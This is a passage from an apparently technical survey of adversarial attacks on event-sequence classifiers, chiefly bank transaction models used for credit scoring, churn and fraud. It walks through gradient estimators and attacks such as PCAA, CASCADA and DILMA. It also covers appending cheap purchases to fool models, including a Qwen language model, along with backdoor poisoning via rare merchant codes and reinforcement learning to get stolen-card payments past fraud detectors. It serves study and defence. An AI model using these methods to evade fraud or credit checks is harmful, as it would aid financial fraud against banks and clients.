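The result is a mixture, and the temperature τ sets how close it is to a single event. For example, the three options in Tom's trace might have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Uniform draws of 0.44, 0.80 and 0.33 would then give noise of about 0.2, 1.5 and −0.1.

| | Document Verification | Initial Review | Credit Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability π | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
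| log π | −0.51 | −1.20 | −2.30 |
| Noise g | 0.20 | 1.50 | −0.10 |
| Sum | −0.31 | 0.30 | −2.40 |
| Share at temperature 1 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Share at temperature 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.000000000002 |

The draw selects Initial Review, although it is not the most probable option. At temperature 1 the model receives a blend that is 62% Initial Review, and at temperature 0.1 the blend is almost entirely Initial Review.

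The lower temperature makes the input more realistic but the gradient less useful. An event's share yᵢ changes with its own log-probability at a rate of yᵢ(1 − yᵢ)/τ. For Initial Review, this rate is 0.24 at temperature 1 and 0.02 at temperature 0.1. The effect of Credit Check's log-probability on Initial Review's share shrinks from −0.026 to about −2 × 10⁻¹¹, so this draw gives the search almost no information about Credit Check.

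Other draws give much larger slopes. If the noise for Document Verification had been 0.8 instead of 0.2, the two leading sums would have been almost equal, and the slope at temperature 0.1 would have been 2.5, over a hundred times larger. In about three quarters of draws at this temperature, one event has a share above 99% and the slopes are small. A few near-ties account for most of the average slope, so an estimate from a handful of draws is unreliable. At temperature 1, one event has a share above 99% in fewer than 2% of draws.

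A high temperature makes the gradient estimates less variable but more biased, because the shares approach equality as τ grows, whatever the probabilities are. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) reports this trade-off in simulations with many successive random choices. At temperature 1, the individual estimates lie close together, but their average moves further from the true gradient with each step. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it gradually, in one experiment to no less than 0.5. In another experiment, a constant temperature of 1 was sufficient.

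Attackers used the method before PCAA. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019) searched for input sentences that make translation models produce very long outputs, and found some that produced outputs 50 times as long as the input. At each position, they gave the original word a starting value of 1 and all others −1, applied a softmax to obtain probabilities, and adjusted the values by gradient steps. They then drew a real sentence from the final distribution. The original word starts with a probability of 71% when there are four options, but less than 4% when there are 187, so these starting values keep the search near the original only when the vocabulary is small. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) also combines independent word distributions with Gumbel-softmax.

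All of these attacks, including PCAA, are meant to optimize an expected loss over real sequences, but during the search they feed the model mixtures. The guarantee of a definite best solution applies to the expected loss, not to its Gumbel-softmax approximation. With the toy classifier, a search at temperature 1 can again settle on blends of Initial Review and Credit Check that score well but fail as attacks once they are rounded to real activities.

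### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator keeps mixtures out of the model. In the forward pass the model receives the definite event that won the draw, in this case Initial Review, or (0, 1, 0). In the backward pass, the gradient flows as if the input had been the smooth version. In the variant that Jang and colleagues combine with Gumbel noise, this is (0.34, 0.62, 0.04) at temperature 1. The estimate is

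∇L(D) · ∂y/∂θ

where D is the definite event, y is the smooth version and θ is the list of values that determine the probabilities. The attacker can read off the loss of a real sequence at each step, and the last sequence drawn is already usable.

The gradient is biased because it comes from a different calculation than the one performed. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) bounds the bias in terms of the mismatch between the definite and smooth embeddings. The toy classifier shows how the bias arises. After drawing Initial Review, the estimator extends the slope there, 4, to Credit Check and predicts that switching would raise the score by 4, when the true change is 0. After drawing Credit Check, it makes the same mistake in the other direction. On average, the two errors push each probability towards one half, so the search ends at the same useless compromise as before, even though the classifier never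 received a mixture.

Whether rounding after training or a biased gradient does more harm depends on the task. In 2016, Jang and colleagues trained networks to compress images of handwritten digits into 20 choices, each among ten options, and evaluated them with definite choices. Training with smooth mixtures gave a loss of 101.5, against 107.8 for straight-through with Gumbel noise and 110.9 for plain straight-through, so rounding raised the loss less than the biased gradient did. For logic gate networks, by contrast, *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses straight-through with Gumbel noise to reduce the gap between the relaxed network and the final discrete one.

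The estimator also needs a slope at the real event, and some models have none. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) notes that the bias is especially troublesome when an objective is defined only for discrete inputs, and proposes an unbiased estimator that evaluates the objective once per estimate. Missing slopes matter for attacks on credit and fraud models because many models for tabular data consist of decision trees, whose output is constant except where it jumps.

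### Less bias or less noise

Newer estimators correct the straight-through gradient in different ways. ReinMax, from 2023, averages the slopes at both events instead of extending the slope at one:

L(B) − L(A) ≈ ½ (∇L(A) + ∇L(B)) · (B − A)

For the toy classifier, the slope from Initial Review to Credit Check is 4 at the start and −4 at the end, so the average is 0, which is correct. Gourevitch and colleagues note that ReinMax is unbiased whenever the function is quadratic, as 4ab is. ReinMax evaluates only one sampled event at each step, but it matches the formula on average.

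Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, found that ReinMax's gradient estimates were noisier than straight-through's, with standard deviations of 7.4 and 2.7 in a small image model. They propose two versions of ReinMax that reduce the noise but add bias. ReinMax-Rao averages over several noise draws that would all have produced the same event. ReinMax-CV subtracts a quantity that varies in step with the estimate, then adds back an estimate of that quantity's average. The extra draws make such estimators about three times slower.

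In a model with eight choices among 64 options each, the test losses were 115.45 for straight-through, 103.35 for ReinMax, 102.96 for ReinMax-CV and 102.76 for ReinMax-Rao, so most of the improvement over straight-through comes from ReinMax itself. With only four options per choice, the original ReinMax did slightly better than ReinMax-CV and ReinMax-Rao. This suggests that reducing noise helps with large vocabularies such as merchant codes, although the differences are small and the experiments involve only images of digits.

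Wang and Bui also explain why a more accurate formula is hard to find. The next standard method of numerical integration, Simpson's rule, needs the slope halfway between the two events, so the model would again have to process a half-and-half event.

Gourevitch and colleagues propose another method, ReDGE, which turns random noise into a near-definite choice over a few denoising steps. Denoising has an exact formula when the choice is among known options, whereas image generators use a trained network for it. With a single step, ReDGE is identical to straight-through. They prove that the gradient vanishes as the last noise level approaches zero, so ReDGE still has the low-temperature problem.

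ReDGE's results vary by task. On 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, it raised the share that a weak generative model solved from 1% to 89%, while the best earlier estimators reached the mid-80s. Without the generative model, the best estimators solved about 95% to 99%, but ReDGE and Gumbel-softmax fell behind. When steering an image generator towards a text description, ReDGE and plain straight-through did about equally well, and ReinMax did much worse. This difference may be partly because the Sudoku penalty is quadratic, which ReinMax handles without bias, while the image score comes from a neural network. The image test is closer to an attack on a neural classifier.

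PCAA could use any of these estimators in place of Gumbel-softmax, because its search needs only a gradient with respect to the probabilities. The published tests of ReinMax-Rao, ReinMax-CV and ReDGE do not include attacks on event sequences, so it is unknown how much these estimators would help there.

### PCAA against greedy search

An attacker can also skip relaxation and try real replacements one after another. In 2023, Xu and colleagues compared PCAA with such searches. Their main dataset comes from intrusion prevention systems, which block attacks on computer networks. Each input has 20 entries, each with 1,103 possible values. The target model is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and sorts inputs into three classes.

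The greedy search first tries every value at every position to find the most influential positions, then picks the best value for each one in turn. A gradient-guided version ranks the positions by gradient instead. The full search tries all combinations of values at the chosen positions. The table gives the attack success rate and the average running time.

| Replacements allowed | Full search | Greedy | Gradient-guided greedy | PCAA |
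|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.11%, 38.5 s | 66.11%, 35.4 s | 41.53%, 2.1 s | 67.56%, 14.0 s |
| 2 | 81.24%, 2,028 s | 71.32%, 38.1 s | 63.72%, 2.0 s | 80.51%, 13.8 s |
| 3 | over 10 hours | 79.44%, 39.9 s | 70.76%, 2.9 s | 88.37%, 13.0 s |
| 5 | over 10 hours | 91.15%, 43.2 s | 82.43%, 4.6 s | 96.63%, 14.6 s |

PCAA came close to the full search where that was feasible, and it took about the same time for every budget. Its success rate was 9 percentage points higher than the greedy search's with two or three replacements and 5 points higher with five. On gene fragments, which have 60 positions but only five possible values, PCAA again succeeded more often with five replacements (92.90% against 83.74%) but took longer (3.0 seconds against 0.9), since gradients save the most time when the vocabulary is large.

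However, the scoring favours PCAA. With one replacement, the full search tries every possible change, so no other attack can find a successful change that it did not try. PCAA still has a higher success rate, by 5 points on a set of news articles (46.31% against 41.22%). This is probably because the search keeps only the replacement with the highest loss, which does not always change the prediction when there are three or more classes. PCAA draws 100 sequences for each of several values of ζ and counts a success if any sequence within the budget changes the prediction. If only 5% of the draws from a distribution succeed, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 99.4%, so the reported success rate hides most of the relaxation gap.

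The running-time comparison also depends on which version of greedy search is used. Xu and colleagues attribute theirs to Yang and colleagues, whose original version needs fewer model evaluations because it ranks positions by blanking out each one once. For a single replacement in the intrusion data, the original needs about 20 + 1,103 = 1,123 evaluations, while the version in the comparison needs 20 × 1,103 + 1,103 = 23,163. The gradient-guided search, which needs about as many evaluations as the original, took 2.1 seconds. The original greedy attack would probably also have been several times faster than PCAA, though its success rate might have been lower than the slower version's.

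## Replacing and appending events in bank transaction histories

In 2021, Fursov and colleagues attacked neural networks that classify bank clients by their card transactions. Some of their attacks draw real merchant codes from a language model. Others take a gradient step in the embedding space and then move to the nearest real code. Fursov and colleagues also compared attacks that rewrite past transactions with attacks that only add new ones. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, still uses their work as its example of attacks on transaction records.

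### Clients can add purchases but not change old ones

Clients cannot change the records of past purchases because the bank keeps them, and each new purchase enters the history after the earlier ones. They can choose a new purchase's merchant code by choosing the shop. They can also keep a purchase off the record by paying in cash, but that too affects only future entries.

Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026), in *πCreds*, build this constraint into the attacker's budget. In their system, a language model processes a person's purchase history and certifies, for example, how much the person knows about electronics. The cost of turning a history x into x′ is

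c(x, x′) = total price of the added purchases, if x is a prefix of x′
c(x, x′) = ∞ otherwise

Edit distance counts replacing a purchase and adding one as equally large changes. If cost is measured in money instead, an attacker can add a purchase by paying its price but cannot replace an existing one at any price.

The constraint also makes the search much smaller. With 187 merchant codes and a history of 86 transactions, there are 15,996 ways to replace one code but only 187 codes to append. Two appended transactions allow 34,969 combinations, which is still few enough to try one by one. Four allow about 1.2 billion, but an attacker who picks the best code for each position in turn needs only 748 model evaluations. Gradients therefore save less work here than in attacks that may change any position.

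Adding a transaction can also remove one, because many models use only a client's latest transactions and drop the oldest when a new one arrives and the window is full. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues, 2023), for example, keeps at most the last 200 transactions in two of its three datasets.

### Sampling codes and following gradients

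The sampling attack of Fursov and colleagues uses a masked language model, a network trained to fill in hidden entries of a sequence, in this case transaction codes and amounts instead of words. The attack hides randomly chosen transactions, draws replacements from the language model's probabilities, and repeats this to get 100 altered histories. It keeps the one that most reduces the substitute model's confidence in the correct class. The attack needs no gradients, and every candidate consists of real codes.

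The gradient attack, adapted from FGSM, picks a random transaction, moves its embedding along the signs of the gradient, and substitutes the code whose embedding is nearest to the result. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, with groceries at (0.2, 0.1), drug stores at (0.9, 1.3) and bookshops at (1.4, −0.6). If both components of the gradient are positive, a step of 1 from groceries leads to (1.2, 1.1). Drug stores are 0.36 away from that point, groceries 1.41 and bookshops 1.71, so the attack replaces the grocery purchase with a drug store purchase. A step of 0.3 would end at (0.5, 0.4), where groceries are still nearest, so the transaction would stay the same. Fursov and colleagues used 30 steps of size 1 and changed one transaction at a time.

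Both attacks have a version that leaves the original history unchanged. The appended gradient attack adds random transactions at the end, four in most tests and six on the loan data, and applies the gradient steps only to those. The appended sampling attack draws two new transactions, or six on the loan data, from the language model. A sequential variant adds one transaction at a time and picks the code that most reduces the probability of the correct class.

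Another variant of the gradient attack accepts a replacement only if a language model finds the new history plausible. It measures plausibility by perplexity:

PP(x) = p(x₁, …, xₙ)^(−1/n)

where p is the probability that the language model assigns to the whole sequence of n transactions. A perplexity of 4 means that the language model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely codes. The attack rejects codes that push the perplexity above a fixed threshold.

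### Four datasets and weak target models

Fursov and colleagues used data from three financial institutions. The accuracies below are for target models that use a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network that learns how much of its hidden state to overwrite after each event.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Clients | Average length | Codes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | One of four age groups | 29,973 | 86.0 | 187 | 56.2% |
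| Age 2 | One of four age groups | 6,886 | 42.5 | 409 | 66.3% |
| Client leaving | Whether the client will leave the bank | 5,000 | 48.4 | 344 | 67.2% |
| Scoring | Whether the client will default on a loan | 332,216 | 268.0 | 400 | 86.2% |

The published figures for the Scoring data are inconsistent. The study reports 268 transactions per client, but its total of 3,117,026 transactions works out to about nine per client.

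The target models were trained on 65% of each dataset and the substitutes on the rest. Both included GRUs, LSTMs and convolutional networks (CNNs). CNNs slide small filters along the sequence and respond to short patterns wherever they occur. Each attack altered 1,000 test histories, so a measured share near one half has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

The study's adversarial accuracy counts unchanged predictions, not correct ones, so comparing it with a model's ordinary accuracy can mislead. On the client-leaving data, the replacement sampling attack changed 31% of the predictions, giving an adversarial accuracy of 0.69. This is slightly above the model's ordinary accuracy of 0.672, which could wrongly suggest that the attack had no effect.

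### What the attacker loses without access to the target

The table gives the share of unchanged predictions for the two appended attacks, so lower values mean stronger attacks.

| Dataset | Appended attack | GRU target, full access | GRU target, GRU substitute | LSTM target, CNN substitute | CNN target, GRU substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | Gradient | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Age 1 | Sampling | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
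| Age 2 | Gradient | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.80 | – |
| Age 2 | Sampling | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.82 | – |
| Client leaving | Gradient | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Client leaving | Sampling | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Scoring | Gradient | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Scoring | Sampling | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The gradient attack was weaker on all four datasets when it had no access to the target's parameters, even if the substitute had the same architecture. On Age 2, the unchanged share rose from 0.05 to 0.19 with a matching substitute, and to 0.80 with a CNN substitute and an LSTM target. This last result, the most extreme in the study, combines two changes, since the substitute's architecture no longer matched the target's and the target was an LSTM instead of a GRU.

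Fursov and colleagues conclude that attacks get markedly worse when the substitute's architecture differs from the target's. The Age 2 results fit this, but the others are mixed. On Age 1, both appending attacks did better against an LSTM with a CNN substitute than against a GRU with a GRU substitute, and the gradient attack changed 98% of a CNN's predictions with a GRU substitute. They suggest that recurrent networks give more weight to the latest events, which would help any attack that appends events. That cannot explain the success against the CNN, which they say treats all positions alike. The tables give one value per combination and no spread over repeated training runs, so chance differences between individual networks may explain part of the pattern.

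An attacker with full access to the model is less effective when limited to adding new transactions. The gradient attack that replaces transactions left at most 9% of predictions unchanged on any dataset, while the version that appends them left 35% unchanged on the client-leaving data. This disadvantage disappears when the attacker uses a GRU substitute. The replacement attack then left 49%, 21%, 47% and 67% of predictions unchanged on the four datasets, compared with 47%, 19%, 46% and 44% for the appending attack. But the appending attack often made more edits. On Age 1, it added four transactions, while the replacement attack changed 1.79 on average.

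On Age 2, the replacement attack changed 79% of the predictions and made 3.46 edits on average, a figure that includes long failed attempts. The attack's normalised accuracy drop of 0.71 is only possible if at least about 80% of the successful attacks needed a single edit.

Short histories were easier to attack. Fursov and colleagues sorted the histories in the customer churn data into five groups by length and found that attacks on longer histories changed the prediction less often and needed more edits when they succeeded.

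### The claim of 80% success with two changes

Fursov and colleagues write that changing no more than two transactions on average fools a model with a probability of at least 0.8. Of their 23 results for a GRU target with a GRU substitute, only the sequential sampling attack on Age 2 meets both conditions. It adds two transactions and has a printed adversarial accuracy of 0.12, meaning that it changed 88% of the predictions. The normalised accuracy drop in the same row should then be 0.88/2 = 0.44, but the reported value is 0.39, which corresponds to 78%. The 0.12 is therefore probably a misprint for 0.22, in which case none of the 23 results supports the claim. On the other three datasets, none of these attacks changed more than 56% of the predictions, however many edits it made.

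The claim holds in a few other tests. Appending two transactions generated by the language model changed 85% of predictions on Age 2 when the attacker had full access to the target model, and 91% on Age 1 when the attacker used a GRU substitute to attack a CNN.

For loans, a high share of changed predictions can also overstate the danger. A client who is likely to default gains if the model predicts repayment, but a reliable client has no reason to look like a defaulter. The attacks try to make the model misclassify both kinds of client, and the results do not separate them. If most clients in the data repay their loans, many of the changed predictions may be from repayment to default.

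### How much an attack has to spend

A new purchase costs money, so Fursov and colleagues tested whether a spending limit stops the attack. They used the gradient attack to append one transaction to each Age 1 history.

| Spending limit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| 300 | 91% |
| 500 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 80% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 96% |

The paper concludes that the limit on the transaction amount makes no difference, because the model relies mostly on the merchant code. But the three lowest limits gave the three lowest success rates, so a larger amount probably helps a little. The test also seems to have given the attacker full access to the target model. When the target and the substitute were separate GRUs, four added transactions changed only 53% of predictions on the same dataset, so one cheap purchase is unlikely to change 91% without that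 access.

Breckenridge and colleagues tested how the amount of money spent on added purchases affects the ratings of a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model rated people's expertise in electronics on a ten-point scale from 20 Amazon purchases worth about $550 in total. The researchers measured the distance from each rating to the nearest of three larger models' ratings. Without an attack, this distance averaged 0.45 points. The attack starts with copies of the cheapest candidate product, swaps in others at random, and keeps the swaps that increase this distance. With $20 of added purchases, the average distance grew to 1.24 points, and with $100 to 1.75. Adding a single purchase generally worked best.

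Both results show that small sums are enough to have an effect, but an attacker can manipulate more of the language model's input because it includes product titles. The attacker deliberately tried products with dollar amounts in their names, which isn't possible with merchant codes.

### Which codes the attacks choose

Fursov and colleagues also measured how ordinary the altered Age 1 histories look. They counted how many of the 187 codes each attack used and how many of the inserted codes already occurred in the client's own history. They compared the attacks with two kinds of random choice.

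| Method | Share of all codes used | Inserted codes already in the history | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, all codes equally likely | 0.99 | 0.47 | 7.49 |
| Random, common codes more likely | 0.37 | 0.99 | 3.02 |
| Replacement, sampling | 0.62 | 0.80 | 4.28 |
| Appended, sampling | 0.77 | 0.58 | 6.01 |
| Replacement, gradient | 0.15 | 0.57 | 4.71 |
| Appended, gradient | 0.08 | 0.11 | 17.76 |

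The appended gradient attack used only about 15 different codes across all clients, and 89% of the codes it added were new to the client. The sampling attacks used a much wider range of codes. But drawing codes at random in proportion to their frequency gives a better perplexity than any of the attacks, and nearly all of the codes inserted this way are already in the client's history. Common codes score well on these measures, so a good score does not show that a client would plausibly make those purchases in that order.

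The comparison leaves out the gradient attack with the plausibility threshold, so the benefit of the threshold is unknown. The threshold did little to weaken the attack. With a GRU substitute, results with and without it were within three percentage points of each other on every dataset.

### Retraining the model and detecting the attack

One of the two defences Fursov and colleagues tested was adversarial training, in which they added altered histories with the correct labels to the training data and trained the model further. On Age 2, about 15,000 such histories were enough to weaken most of the attacks, though the sampling attack still worked to some extent. This was more than three times the number of clients in the target model's original training data, and the protection applies to the particular attack that produced the examples. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026)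 reports a similar pattern for loans between private individuals, where the improvement was largest when the attack in the test matched the one used in training.

The graph of these results shows the model's ordinary accuracy, 0.663, as a reference line for the adversarial accuracy. At an adversarial accuracy of 0.663, the attack still changes about a third of the predictions, so reaching this line does not mean that the model has recovered.

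The second defence was a separate GRU trained to tell real histories from altered ones. Half of the test histories were altered, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Attack | Age 1 | Age 2 | Client leaving | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, sampling | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.661 | 0.422 |
| Replacement, gradient | 0.493 | 0.946 | 0.800 | 0.953 |
| Appended, sampling | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.967 | 0.988 |
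| Appended, gradient | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 1.000 |

The detector identified the appended gradient attack almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on replacements drawn from the language model. Fursov and colleagues conclude that attacks based on generative models are the hardest to defend against, but the one that escaped detection requires replacing old transactions, which a client cannot do. The detector caught appended samples from the same language model with an accuracy of at least 0.967.

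This result depends on training the detector on examples of the attack, and an attacker who knows about the detector could search for purchases that fool both models. False alarms are another problem, because altered histories would be rare in practice. If 100 of 100,000 histories are altered, a detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would catch 99 attacks and flag 999 honest clients.

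### Later work on transaction models

GRUs remained strong models for this kind of data for some years. *EBES* (2024), a benchmark for classifying event sequences, ranked three GRU-based methods at the top, ahead of transformers.

It is still unclear whether attacks carry over between model architectures. *Designing an attack-defense game* (Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2023) describes a later competition on loan-default data and found that attacks did severe damage with full access to the target model, but little more damage than random changes when the target had a different architecture. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports that card payments altered to fool one model also had a high success rate against a structurally different one. But its attacks change the features of single payments in a table, and many of those features can vary continuously.

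An attacker who can tamper with training can plant a backdoor instead of searching for the right purchases. Ermilova and colleagues planted backdoors that activate when one or two rare merchant codes appear at the end of a history. In one version, they retrained only the embeddings of two rare codes, so the model behaved exactly as before on histories without those codes. On data labelled by marital status, the codes produced the attacker's chosen answer for 82% to 86% of clients, depending on the architecture. On data about clients leaving a bank, the range was 41% to 67%. The backdoor worked in transformers, recurrent networks and convolutional networks.

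*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a thief with a stolen card can choose the amount and similar details of a new payment but, unlike the card's owner, doesn't know the card's history, which the fraud detector summarises in some of its features. The attack uses reinforcement learning to learn from which payments go through, without a substitute model. In simulated data with all the history features hidden, it succeeded in 97% of 4,000 attempts against a neural network, but in only 28% against a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Imitating the statistics of genuine payments succeeded in 33% of attempts against the neural network and 26% against the random forest. On real card payments, with half of the features unknown and another quarter fixed, 64% of attempts got past the random forest. Every attempt requires a real payment, and the thief can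 lose the card if a payment is blocked, so the method suits only criminals with many stolen cards.

Results also depend heavily on whether the attacker applies the rules during the search or afterward. On a set of loan records, *FraudBench* (2026) found an average of 3.7 successful and feasible attacks when the search ignored the rules and a filter then discarded impossible results. When the search followed the rules and changed only features that an applicant controls, the average was 2,832.3. An append-only attack on a transaction history takes the second approach, because its search excludes changes to old entries.

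Banks and payment companies now use models that take in more than a list of codes. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 7 billion parameters that scores card payments for Ant International. It combines the histories of the user, the card and the device with features of the current payment and a graph of connections between users, so a few extra purchases change only part of its input. In a live test from June to October 2026, it reduced the overall loss rate by 38% compared with a model built from decision trees. Some of its histories are short, averaging 7.8 events for one group of merchants, and short histories were the easiest to attack in the 2021 study. Fraudsters already use a manual form of the appended attack, called account nurturing, where they build up routine-looking activity before misusing an account. Han and colleagues report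 that the patterns their model learned in pretraining help distinguish this behaviour.

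## Training a generator to write the altered sequence

The searches described so far start over for every sequence. PCAA, for example, needed about 14 seconds for each intrusion record. An attacker with thousands of sequences to alter can instead train a generator, a neural network that takes in the original sequence and outputs the altered one. According to *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* (2025), earlier researchers in computer security used a recurrent network to generate extra events for the behaviour records that detectors classify.

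### Paying for the attack in advance

Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, compared a trained generator with repeated gradient steps. They worked with continuous time series, so the difficulties of discrete events do not affect the comparison. Their generator G outputs a change of at most ε at each point of the series:

δ = ε · tanh(G(x))

Training adjusts the generator G to raise the error of a fixed target model. After training, each attack takes one pass through G and no gradient computations. The comparison attack, a ten-step version of FGSM, needs ten gradient computations on the target model for every series.

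The largest dataset has 613 training series, and each round of training needs one gradient computation per series. Training typically levelled off after 10 to 100 rounds, which would take as many gradient computations as running the ten-step attack on about 600 to 6,000 series. A generator therefore saves computation only if the attacker has more series than that to attack, though it also helps an attacker who needs results quickly or will lose access to the model.

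The single-pass generator was faster per series than the ten-step attack but usually weaker. Across nine combinations of dataset and target model, the ten-step attack changed more predictions in six and the generator in three, even though the published generator figures are the best results from several network designs. Where the gap was largest, the generator changed 46% of predictions and the ten-step attack changed 89%.

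The generator's output function also differs between training and attack. In training, Baronov and colleagues use tanh, which gives values between −1 and 1 and lets gradients through. At attack time, they replace it with the sign function, so that every change has the full size ε. The relaxation gap is a larger mismatch of the same kind for a generator of events.

### Moving through an encoder's space

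In *Gradient-based adversarial attacks* (2020), Fursov and colleagues still search separately for each input, but in a continuous space. An encoder E turns the sequence x into a list of numbers, z = E(x), and a decoder D turns such a list back into a sequence. Both are recurrent networks, trained together to restore sequences after random swaps, deletions, replacements and insertions. The attacker can change z by any amount, because the decoder always outputs real events.

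Their gradient attack, CASCADA, looks for the z that minimises

C(z) + λ · DL(z, z₀)

Here z₀ is the encoding of the original sequence, and C(z) is a substitute classifier's probability for the class under attack, computed directly from z. DL is a network's estimate of the edit distance to the original, and λ is its weight. The search produces 100 points, and the decoder turns each into a sequence. The attacker keeps the sequence that changes the predicted class with the fewest edits.

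The relaxation gap arises in decoding. The gradient describes how C changes with z, but the target model receives D(z). If every point near the encoding of Tom's trace decodes to E I D C, the substitute's score can keep falling while the decoded sequence stays the same.

A Monte Carlo variant needs no gradients. It adds random noise to z, decodes the result and accepts the move with probability

α = exp(−w/σ₁ − s/σ₂)

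where w is the number of edits, s is one if the predicted class is unchanged and zero otherwise, and σ₁ and σ₂ set how much each matters. If both are 2, the walk accepts a candidate with two edits 37% of the time if the class changes and 22% of the time if it does not. Standard Monte Carlo walks compare the proposed point with the current one. This formula uses only the proposed point, so the walk leaves a good point as readily as a bad one.

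The target model was a logistic regression on weighted event counts. The main competing method was HotFlip, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every possible replacement and makes the most promising ones.

| Attack | Transactions: fall in accuracy | Transactions: edits divided by length | Health insurance: fall in accuracy | Health insurance: edits divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
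| HotFlip | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Random walk | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Monte Carlo walk | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| CASCADA | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.49 |

The Monte Carlo walk did the most damage on the transaction data, but it rewrote about seven transactions in an average history of ten, while HotFlip changed about one. HotFlip also had the highest normalised accuracy drop on both datasets and on a third dataset of news headlines. The encoder-based attacks, however, produced more ordinary sequences, with lower perplexity than HotFlip's on all three datasets.

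CASCADA is also supposed to follow limits on its edits, such as only adding transactions. The networks receive a list of permitted operations, but the published procedure has no step that enforces the list. On the news headlines, an attack limited to swapping the positions of words lowered accuracy by 0.61, compared with 0.62 without limits. The target model uses word counts, which such swaps do not change unless the counts include word pairs, so the decoder probably made other edits as well.

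### DILMA, step by step

Squeezing a whole sequence into one encoding can lose detail when the sequence is long. In *Differentiable Language Model* (2020), Fursov and colleagues therefore use a masked language model, which gives a separate output for each position. Their attack is called DILMA, short for Differentiable Language Model Attack, and its language model is a small transformer. On Tom's trace, the attack would proceed as follows:

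1. The language model receives E I D C and outputs a score for every possible activity at each of the four positions.
2. A straight-through Gumbel-softmax draw turns the scores into a real sequence, such as E I I C.
3. A substitute classifier computes the probability that the new trace still belongs to the original class, rejection. A separate network estimates its edit distance from the original.
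4. The attacker combines the two numbers into a loss and computes its gradient with respect to the language model's weights.
5. A gradient step changes some of these weights, usually those in the last layers, and the process repeats.

The loss is

L = β (1 − DL(x′, x))² − log(1 − C(x′))

where C(x′) is the substitute's probability for the original class and DL(x′, x) is the estimated edit distance. The distance term is zero at exactly one edit, and β sets its weight. The classifier term shrinks as the substitute becomes less confident in the original class. The table shows both terms for β = 1, a perfect distance estimate and made-up probabilities of rejection.

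| Output | Edits | Probability of rejection | Distance term | Classifier term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E I D C | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 2.30 | 3.30 |
| E I I C | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| E I I I | 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.22 | 1.22 |
| I I I I | 3 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.11 | 4.11 |

The single replacement has the lowest loss, although the other altered traces fool the substitute more thoroughly. The distance term penalizes an unchanged trace as much as one with two edits, which pushes the search away from the original.

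After the last round, the attacker picks the sequence with the fewest actual edits from all those, in any round, that fool the substitute. One version takes the most probable event at each position, and a stronger one, DILMA with sampling, draws several sequences per round. A simpler attack, SamplingFool, skips the fine-tuning and draws sequences from the original language model.

DILMA resets the generator to its pretrained weights before each new sequence and fine-tunes it again, so each attack takes many training steps instead of a single pass. The generator's output has the same length as its input, so it can replace events but not insert them, and a bank client, who can only add purchases, could not use it.

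### Errors in the learned distance

Edit distance is always a whole number, so it has no useful gradient. DILMA replaces it with a network that encodes the two sequences as vectors z and z′, joins z, z′ and |z − z′| into one vector, and uses that to estimate the distance. The network was trained on about two million pairs, including real sequences paired with randomly changed copies and pairs of unrelated sequences.

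Suppose this network overestimates the distance of E I I C as 1.8 and underestimates that of I I I I as 1.1. The distance terms become 0.64 and 0.01 instead of 0 and 4, and the losses become 1.15 and 0.12. The search now selects I I I I, which replaces three of the four activities. Such errors are especially harmful in an attack because the search looks for low losses, including those caused only by estimation errors.

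The learned distance in CASCADA had a mean error of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a history of ten transactions, one edit changes the true distance by 0.1, so the mean error was larger than the effect of one edit. The paper's printed formula for this distance, ½(cos + 1), also gives 1 for two identical sequences, whose distance should be 0. Unless the formula is a misprint, minimising it would drive the altered sequence away from the original.

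Research on recognizing text in photographs had a similar problem. *Learning Surrogates via Deep Embedding* (2020) reports that a distance network trained on randomly distorted words gave poor estimates for a text-recognition model's actual mistakes. Training the network only on the recognition model's outputs made the estimates accurate but did not improve the recognition model, which suggests that the gradients were still poor. Training on a mixture of both worked better.

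Patel and Matas (2021), in *FEDS*, found that even this learned distance failed on a large fraction of training examples. They also computed the true distance and ignored every example whose estimate was off by more than 0.25. This lowered the reader's total edit distance by 11.2% on average compared with standard training. An attacker could apply the same check during the search, since the true distance is easy to compute. DILMA uses the true distance only at the end, to choose among sequences it has already generated.

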